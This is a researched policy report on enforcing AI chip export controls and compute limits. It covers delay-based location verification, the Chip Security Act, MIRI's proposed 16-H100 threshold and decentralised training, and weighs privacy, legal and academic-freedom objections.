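BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access limits capacity rather than total work, so an auditor enforcing it would mainly need to know how many chips a customer could use at once. A customer could divide its work among several cloud companies, and detecting that would require the companies to share information.

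International nuclear inspectors concentrated on declared sites in the 1980s and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. Avellar and Grunewald cite this failure to argue that inspections should be part of a wider system. The same limit applies to AI chips, because all ten methods start from a known chip, site or customer. A gaming card bought second-hand for cash may not appear in any register.

### How a delay shows where a chip is

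A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that a chip is near the sender. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposed using reply times to check the location of exported chips. It rejected satellite positioning because equipment costing about $200 can fake the signals, which are also unreliable inside data centres.

A later paper with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven professors to set out the procedure in detail. In simplified form, it works like this:

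1. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs a reply with a secret key that its manufacturer stored inside it. The signature identifies the chip, and the new number prevents anyone from reusing an old reply.
3. The landmark measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply. It repeats this about 20 times and keeps the shortest time, which network congestion has affected least.
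4. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.
5. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be in the area where all their circles overlap.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so

maximum distance = 5 × 200 = 1,000 km.

If the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, this rules out southern China, which is more than 1,800 km away. It doesn't show that the chip is in Malaysia, because Singapore and the far south of Thailand are also within the circle. Ruling out mainland China is harder for chips in Taiwan, because the Chinese coast is less than 200 km from Taipei. A landmark in Taipei would need a reply in well under 2 milliseconds.

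A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because the chip may be far away or the network may be slow. A holder can add delay but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so delaying the reply never makes a chip look closer than it is. Delay only leaves the location uncertain, so inspectors have to decide whether a long run of slow replies justifies a visit.

### Field tests and open problems

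Earlier studies located ordinary internet computers in Europe with median errors of under 100 km. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports tests on AI chips in machines rented from cloud providers. The tests used 169 volunteer-hosted devices around the world to time replies from a server with a B200, a recent Nvidia data-centre chip. After one impossible result was discarded, the remaining devices placed the server within 44 km of its claimed site and ruled out all 11 false locations. The nearest device received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the server within 79 km of it. For a server with a V100, a chip from 2017, the error was up to 270 km because the nearest reliable device was farther away.

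Precision depends heavily on having a landmark nearby. In another test, on a machine in Bulgaria, the best measurement narrowed the location only to a radius of 3,168 km. This ruled out New York and Tokyo but not Reykjavik, which is more than 3,000 km from the true site.

These tests timed replies from a network port on the server, not from the chip, so they located the server's internet connection. To identify the chip, Alpay and Alpay separately measured tiny differences in how quickly its parts reach its memory. This "fingerprint" shows which chip ran their program, but the network timing alone doesn't prove that the same chip was behind the connection.

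Fingerprints could also replace the secret keys, which a skilled adversary with physical access might extract. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tested 24 H200s and identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time from one measurement and every time from two. But each measurement took about 2.9 seconds, and an inspector couldn't distinguish a 1 per cent variation in that time (29 milliseconds) from an extra 2,900 km of distance. They also haven't shown that the fingerprints stay stable over a chip's lifetime.

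Ordinary networks cause a similar problem because their reply times vary. An inspector has to accept the slowest replies from chips that are where they should be, and each extra millisecond of tolerance lets a chip be about 100 km farther away. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a 5G radio in the same package as the chip and using a private mobile network at each approved site. In simulations, this reduced the variation in legitimate reply times from about 39 milliseconds on a standard 5G network to 2.6 milliseconds, which cuts the uncertainty about a chip's location from about 3,900 km to 260 km. The design needs new hardware, so it can't be used on the millions of chips already in use. Rajaraman and colleagues intend it for data centres and business sites, not for consumer cards in homes.

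Adversaries with enough money and skill may be able to relay replies, tamper with a chip or take control of a landmark. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering detectable, as nuclear safeguards do, because complete protection is unrealistic. A chip in a shipping crate can't reply, so these checks miss anything that happens between the factory and the first time someone connects the machine.

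### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software for monitoring large groups of its chips. The software can estimate which country a chip is in from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, which summarises a Reuters report. Nvidia released the product in 2026 as Fleet Intelligence and markets it mainly for finding faults and keeping inventories.

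The software is free for data-centre customers, and Nvidia has published the code of the program they install, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*. Customers decide whether to install it and can remove it later. This suits a cloud company that wants to prove where its chips are, but a smuggler would not install it.

Nvidia's software is also weakest on the chips that matter most in the smuggling cases. According to Nvidia's installation guide, the software supports attestation, in which a chip signs evidence of its identity, only on the Blackwell generation and newer. It runs without attestation on the H100 and H200, which belong to the previous generation, Hopper. Avellar and Grunewald report that a basic location check has worked on H100s in a prototype, so this seems to be a limit of the current product rather than the chip.

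### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require exported AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering (CSIS, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

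The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement, which covers chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable checks for illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable", according to the passage quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

The bill doesn't necessarily require chips to report their location. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would also allow periodic site audits, certification by a company headquartered in the United States, location checks through landmark servers, or other mechanisms that the Commerce Secretary approves. Under that wording, an American cloud company could certify its own chips in a foreign data centre, but a foreign university would need audits or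 location checks.

Rehman, who writes as a non-expert, objects that "periodic" audits needn't be random or unannounced, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. The Commerce Department could fix this when it writes the detailed rules.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. The December defence bill includes a chip-tracking measure, though negotiators may have changed the March wording. CSET recommends letting companies choose a method during a testing period before BIS decides whether to require one.

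### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The tests on rented machines support Foster on the basic timing method, but they don't establish that it would work on millions of chips whose owners may be trying to defeat it.

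Critics also argue that a chip's location means little without context. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good objection to relying on location alone, and audits of rented computing partly address it. But a location check could have helped to answer the simpler question of whether Megaspeed's missing chips were still in its data centres.

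Privacy matters more for individuals than for companies. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says location checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. IAPS says its method doesn't allow unilateral monitoring, because owners use it to prove roughly where their chips are. With an error of 44 km or more, the checks wouldn't reveal a street address. But a register would link each chip to a named person, the chip's internet address could narrow down the location, and frequent checks would show when a home computer was on. Owners would also have little choice if the law made the checks compulsory.

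Foreign buyers may worry about what else location-check software can do. Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) discusses China's 2025 accusation that Nvidia built tracking and remote shutdown features into its chips. A location check doesn't need a shutdown feature, and publishing the code lets outsiders inspect it. CSET also proposes having an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers. This would limit conflicts of interest, though BIS certification may not do much to reassure a foreign government.

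On the commercial side, supporters reply that location checks would let BIS approve more exports. CAIS Action Fund argues that without them, BIS must choose between broad restrictions that push customers towards Chinese chips and generous approvals that allow more smuggling. This argument holds only if BIS loosens licensing for buyers who accept the checks, such as the Malaysian university that now needs a licence for a single H100.

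False alarms are a problem for honest owners. If an inspector's time limit rejects one honest reply in a thousand, a daily check of a million chips would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Rajaraman and colleagues would flag a chip only after nine failures in 1,000 checks. The chance of wrongly flagging a chip in any such run is then about one in a million, provided the failures are independent. A faulty router could break that assumption by causing nine failures in a row.

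### A cluster, a server and a single card

The methods look very different when applied to small holders. The table compares a university with 1,000 H100s, a small office with one eight-chip server and a person with an RTX 4090 at home. It uses a hypothetical cost of $5,000 per site visit, including travel and staff time.

| | University cluster | Office server | Card at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the chip sign a location reply? | Yes, in a prototype | Yes, in a prototype | No built-in support |
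| Is it online? | Usually, behind a firewall | Perhaps | Only when the computer is on |
| Who would consent? | University management | The director | The resident |
| Search in the US without consent | Usually needs a warrant | Usually needs a warrant | Needs a warrant, except in an emergency |
| Cost of a site visit per chip | $5 | $625 | $5,000 |

A location check costs far less than a visit for the office server, and would for the card at home if the card supported one. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, the landmarks would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip per year. An annual visit to the university costs about the same, at $5 per chip. CSET calls the overall cost of location checks "feasible but non-trivial". Owners would also have to set up their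 networks, which takes roughly as long for one server as for a small cluster.

The university is the easiest to check. Its administrators can open the firewall to the landmarks once for all 1,000 chips, and they can spare one if asked to return it. A university abroad also has a reason to agree, since BIS can make inspections a condition of the licence and the university will want more chips later. Management may still hesitate if the cluster holds medical data or a partner's confidential work. A blacklisted Chinese university has no licence for BIS to attach conditions to, and BIS has no practical way to send an inspector there.

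The office server has the same chips, but perhaps nobody there knows how to configure the connection. The person who must consent may also be the person under suspicion. If the office belongs to a shell company, the server may never have been there. Finding an empty room gives an inspector useful evidence but doesn't recover the chips. Requests to return the chips may not recover them either, because a shell company that has already served its purpose can ignore them.

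American law makes routine inspections difficult for all three. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* and *See v. City of Seattle*, both from 1967, the Supreme Court held that inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a home, or business premises closed to the public, if the occupant refuses. The Court allows exceptions for a few closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing, but has never treated owning computers as one of them. Owning AI chips in the United States requires no licence, so investigators would need evidence of a crime, such as an attempted illegal export, to get a criminal search warrant. Abroad, American officials need the host government's cooperation and usually the occupant's consent.

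Gaming cards are the hardest case. Alpay and Alpay note that Nvidia's built-in attestation does not cover consumer cards, but they took a stable fingerprint from an RTX 5090, a newer gaming card, over six hours at full load. In principle, manufacturers could record such fingerprints before sale, but this would not help with cards already sold. A card that stops replying may be in China, or its owner may have switched off the computer.

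A search from outside would not help much either. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can detect undeclared data centres by their heat, but the RTX 5090 in that test drew only about 384 watts, less than a small electric heater. Police also need a warrant to point a thermal imager at a private home, as the Supreme Court held in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001).

A single card is easiest to inspect when it crosses a border, because nobody has to visit the owner's home and American courts generally let customs officers search luggage without a warrant, including luggage leaving the country. The officer would still need to recognise the card and know that its destination requires a licence. A student flying to China from Singapore wouldn't pass through American customs, and Singapore's government doesn't enforce American export controls.

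## Proposals for compute limits that bind every holder

American export law does not limit how many AI chips a person may own in the United States. Some researchers want each country to account for the chips within its borders, whoever owns them. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

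### An agreement with a line at 16 chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition of states led by the United States and China. Member states would stop all work towards superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for any above 10²². Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not yet exist.

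A government can't enforce a limit on training unless it knows where the chips are, so the draft also covers hardware. States would have to monitor any set of AI chips that is faster than 16 H100s or has more memory than they do (1,280 gigabytes). Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, connected by fast links or working together on a task. Two servers with eight H100s each would be exempt, but adding a third in the same building would bring all three under the rules.

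Each state would have 120 days to find these clusters, place them in declared facilities and register them with the coalition's technical body. The state would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken and surplus chips would count as working ones until officials certified their destruction, so a university could no longer sell an old cluster as scrap.

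Owners would still legally own their chips. Large data centres could mostly stay where they are, under inspection. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to move to a secure facility, and their owners would use them remotely. The US government might have to use its constitutional power to take private property in return for compensation.

Anyone could keep a holding of up to 16 H100-equivalents without declaring it. The owner could not combine it with other holdings, move it between sites to avoid monitoring or use it for banned training. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to watch chip sales for signs that someone was building a larger cluster. The draft also provides protected channels and incentives for whistleblowers.

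These duties depend on having chips, whereas duties under export law mostly depend on sending them somewhere. A company, a university or a private person with 17 H100s would have to declare them. Shell companies would also be less useful for avoiding the duties, because chips in one room count as one set even if ten companies own them.

### Where the number 16 comes from

An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and a year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds. Sixteen of them running at full speed for a year would therefore perform

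16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 10²⁴ operations,

which is exactly the proposed ceiling. Real training runs get less out of their chips. At 40 per cent of full speed, the total is about 4 × 10²³ a year, and the largest exempt cluster would need two and a half years to reach the ceiling. Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent and arrive at two years. They accept that such a cluster could reach 10²², the level that requires approval, in about a week.

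The drafters also wanted to avoid restricting hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and individuals rarely own that many. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, because finding clusters of fewer than about 100 chips may be quite difficult. Even so, the drafters would let the technical body reduce the limit, perhaps to eight.

The price protects small owners less than it seems to. The draft's definition of an AI chip may include hardware that people can repurpose for AI, such as gaming cards. Sixteen H100s have a combined TPP of about 253,000, so the equivalent number of RTX 4090s is

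253,000 ÷ 5,285 ≈ 48,

which would have cost about $77,000 at $1,600 each. Few hobbyists own 48 gaming cards, but a small animation studio or a former cryptocurrency miner might. Newer data-centre chips also reach the limit sooner. Eight B200s have the 16-bit speed of about 18 H100s, so a university department that bought a single server of this kind would have to declare it. The American small-order exemption of 2025, by contrast, would have let a foreign university import more than 100 times the 16-chip limit every year.

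In public discussion of the draft, one critic called the limit too strict. The largest training runs had used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take 16 H100s nearly 2,000 years by the critic's calculation. Since those runs had not caused a catastrophe, the critic suggested a limit of about 64 H100s. A cluster that size would still need about 50 years to match those runs, even if algorithms became ten times as efficient.

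One of the drafters replied that most of the disagreement came from the ceiling, which is 500 times lower than the critic's figure. Another reader pointed out that algorithms had improved far more than tenfold over the previous 50 years. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded the ceiling by mid-2025, including V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at about 3 × 10²⁴. They set it below those models because they expect better algorithms to get more dangerous results from the same computing.

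### Finding clusters that nobody declares

The draft's timetable starts with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could break the ceiling fastest.

| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Deadline for registration | Methods the drafters rate very useful to domestic authorities |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, satellite images, interviews |
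| 1,000 | Day 10 | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | Day 100 | Mandatory reporting, inspections, compensation, interviews, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
| 16 | Year 2 | Mandatory reporting, compensation, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
| 1 | Never | None |

Satellites and electricity records would not reveal the smallest clusters, because an H100 draws about 700 watts and sixteen draw around 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. Authorities would have to rely on documents and people. They would collect several years of sales records from chip makers, server builders and distributors, then compare them with what owners had declared. Scher and colleagues expect records of academic purchases to be readily available, which again makes universities the easiest small holders to find.

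Governments could also buy chips from their owners, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move their chips to a monitored facility. Police could pose as buyers or sellers and watch repair shops and smuggling networks. Manufacturers could add location checks to software updates, though owners could refuse to install the updates.

Most of these methods work on people who are willing to cooperate or are still buying or selling chips. Someone who bought 20 second-hand H100s for cash before the agreement and told no one might escape all of them. The drafters rate whistleblowers as only somewhat useful to domestic authorities for holdings of every size that owners must register.

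Under the proposal's own assumptions, a hidden cluster of 50 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 234 days, but authorities would have two years to find it. Until they did, the limit would depend heavily on the owner's fear of getting caught.

An owner might also move to a country outside the coalition. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, answers that the coalition would deny such countries chips and bar its members' citizens and companies from helping banned projects anywhere. A researcher who moved abroad to continue would risk arrest. These measures could stop a large laboratory from relocating, but a traveller could still carry a few chips abroad.

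### Training across many small sites

The exemption for small holdings would be harmless if their owners could not combine them. Chips that train a model together normally exchange corrections after every batch of data, which requires very fast links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that the ordinary method would take 5,000 years to train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size over home internet connections. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging compressed updates with the others.

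Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish distributed training, which spreads a run across several clusters, from decentralised training, in which members of a community contribute the computing power. Policy debates often confuse the two. Distributed training does not necessarily make a run harder to detect. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a run across a dozen sites that would together use 10 gigawatts, and inspectors could hardly overlook any of those sites.

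Runs over the ordinary internet have been much smaller. A common estimate of a run's size is six operations for each parameter, or adjustable number in the model, and each token, or unit of text. For Covenant-72B, the largest of these runs, that gives

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
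| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | About 3 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 4.8 × 10²³ |

Training Covenant-72B used nearly half the compute allowed under the proposed ceiling. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that at least 70 participants contributed, about 17 of them at any one time. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. The chips spent about 94 per cent of their time computing instead of waiting for data. The model performed roughly as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the usual way and released in 2023.

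This run doesn't prove that exempt holdings can do the same, because the organisers expected each participant to have at least eight B200s, which exceeds the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Under MIRI's agreement, every participant would have had to declare its chips, and the run would have needed approval.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, found in a simulation that holdings under the limit could jointly pass 10²⁴ operations, and considers existing technical countermeasures insufficient. Rahman works at MIRI, the organisation that proposed the limit.

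The simulation's results for the largest runs are uncertain because it extrapolates from experiments with much smaller models and fewer sites, and efficiency falls as the number of sites grows. Its result for 10²⁴ FLOP is much more credible, since Covenant-72B has already come within about a factor of two of that amount.

Rahman recommended adding the memory limit, which the current draft includes, because memory restricts how large a model each site can hold. The limit would make evasion more expensive but would not prevent it. Rahman also recommends a chip register with location verification, inspections at short notice and rewards for whistleblowers. Rahman rejects limits on internet speed as an extreme burden on everyone else, and thinks monitoring internet traffic would achieve very little.

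A secret run across many sites would also need many people to install and maintain the machines, and any of them could report it. An operator could hire fewer staff by inviting volunteers, as Covenant did, but investigators could then join as volunteers.

### How far small holdings can go

Epoch AI's 2025 analysis found that training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest runs of any kind, but were still about 1,000 times smaller. If both trends held, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. But Epoch AI expects volunteer networks to run short of chips first, and thinks they are unlikely to catch up this decade.

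That is reassuring for rules aimed at the largest models, but much less so for MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached a peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A training network with that much computing power could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, about 20 times the ceiling.

Small clusters also matter for research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new algorithms behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these algorithms with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, an amount Scher calls effectively undetectable. Some would have needed testing on larger clusters before a company could rely on them.

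Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given ability. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year. To keep the same control over what people can train, a government would have to lower its limit at the same rate. After two years of threefold progress, the limit would be

16 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.8 H100s.

At the 60-fold rate, it would fall to about 0.27 of an H100 after one year, less than one RTX 4090. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and say it would be morally undesirable to try. They therefore propose restricting research into better algorithms as well. Any chip limit meant to last for decades seems to need such a restriction, unless algorithms stop improving on their own.

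Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If someone released a catastrophically dangerous model, people with exempt holdings could probably run it, and the 16-chip limit would no longer be enough. MIRI's draft allows people to keep using existing models because MIRI assumes that none of them is that dangerous.

### Privacy

Anyone planning a training run above 10²² operations would have to give the technical body the code and supervised access to the data. For a hospital or medical school, that data could include patient records. The draft would require a log of who looked at the data and bar inspectors from taking any of it away.

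A person who had to move 17 chips to a monitored building would lose physical control of them. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very burdensome, because cloud customers already use chips in other people's buildings. But cloud customers choose to do this and can keep sensitive work on their own machines.

The search for undeclared clusters could affect people who own no AI chips, because investigators would sometimes search the wrong place. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with research restrictions, including interviews, search warrants, software that monitors employees, and polygraph tests, whose reliability as a screening tool is unproven. Scher warns that some of the 28 may prove undesirable on closer inspection. One suggested safeguard is for an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, to approve searches.

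Such an agreement would not remove the need for warrants in the United States. When Congress put the international ban on chemical weapons into American law in 1998, it required inspectors to obtain a warrant if an owner refused them entry. A similar law for AI chips would protect people's homes, but it would make small clusters harder to find.

### Academic freedom

Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, shows what the ceiling would mean for academics. In Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the project describes a model with 535 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion for any one token. Its planned 18 trillion tokens require about

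6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations,

two and a half times the ceiling. The Chinese technology site Huxiu, in Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), gives a planned total of 2.7 × 10²⁴ and says the run uses 11 large Nvidia systems. Together these have the 16-bit speed of about 1,800 H100s. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife donated the computing power.

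Marin publishes its code, data and failed experiments during training so that outsiders can study how a large model develops. MIRI's agreement would ban the run even though it is public. The technical body could make exceptions for work such as medical technology or safety evaluations, but a general-purpose model like Marin's would not obviously qualify.

Smaller academic projects would also need permission. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve in writing any run above 10²² operations, and the run could use only techniques on an official list. A university in Brazil would therefore need both governments' consent for a project that takes 16 H100s about nine days at 40 per cent of full speed.

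The research ban would reach even further, making it unlawful to fund, supervise, teach or publish banned research, according to the MIRI Technical Governance Team. American export law, by contrast, exempts fundamental research because scientists intend to publish it. Professors would have to know which research was banned, but the draft leaves much of that for officials to decide.

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that without a research ban, progress in algorithms would undo the limit on chips. They add that governments already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons. They expect the ban to affect mainly the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to advance the most capable models. It would be harder to enforce than restrictions on nuclear weapons, because a bomb needs rare materials while a new algorithm may need only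 one server. Whether the ban is justified depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is without it.

### Concentration of power

Barnett suggests that governments limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent from cloud companies instead. Chips would then stay in a few large data centres, where officials could find them. But five American companies already own most of the world's AI computing power. A university that could only rent would depend on companies that may compete with its research, raise their prices or refuse to serve it.

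Kryś and colleagues list less concentration of power among the possible benefits of decentralised training, along with training on private data that its owners would not otherwise share. Ansari reports a broader objection to governing compute from Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing". In Mueller's view, governing it as a general capability would require total control over distributed computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic at best.

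Scher and colleagues reply that an unrestricted race would concentrate power far more, because between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. They propose narrow legal powers, shared international control and transparency to prevent abuse. Their reply is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it is a weaker defence of the 16-chip limit, because a government could try to prevent such a race by regulating only the largest clusters. The agreement would also concentrate power, since the United States and China would be the only initial members of its governing council and each would have a veto.

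### Rules for large clusters and cloud companies

Most existing rules exclude small holders by setting much higher thresholds. The table shows the thresholds that Rahman lists and the time needed to reach each one at 40 per cent of full 8-bit speed.

| Rule | Threshold, in operations | Time with 1,000 H100s | Time with 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 to January 2025: report the run | 10²⁶ | 4 years | 250 years |
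| California's SB 53: publish safety information and report incidents | 10²⁶ | 4 years | 250 years |
| EU AI Act: test the model for safety | 10²⁵ | 5 months | 25 years |
| MIRI's agreement: banned | 10²⁴ | 2 weeks | 2.5 years |
| MIRI's agreement: approval needed | 10²² | 3.5 hours | 9 days |

A university with 1,000 H100s would probably never reach the American thresholds. The executive order also required owners to report large clusters, but only those capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit speed. These rules mainly require reports and tests, so they give developers less reason to hide a training run than a ban would. A company that split a run into small pieces to evade them would mostly avoid paperwork, whereas under a ban it would gain a model it could not otherwise have.

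Other proposals put the main duty on cloud companies. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers train large models. The rule could be enforced without entering homes or laboratories, but it would not cover chips that people own themselves. Ansari also warns that a customer could divide a training run among several providers and stay below each one's reporting threshold.

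Rules for large clusters are enough if only very large training runs are dangerous. If 10²⁴ operations can already produce a dangerous model, those rules miss most of the risk, and nobody can yet say reliably which is true. Barnett argues that governments should act early because they may not recognise the point at which control becomes impossible. Tracking new chip sales is the easiest way to start, since almost all advanced chips come from a few factories. It would not cover chips that people already own, including the cards and servers that are hardest to find.
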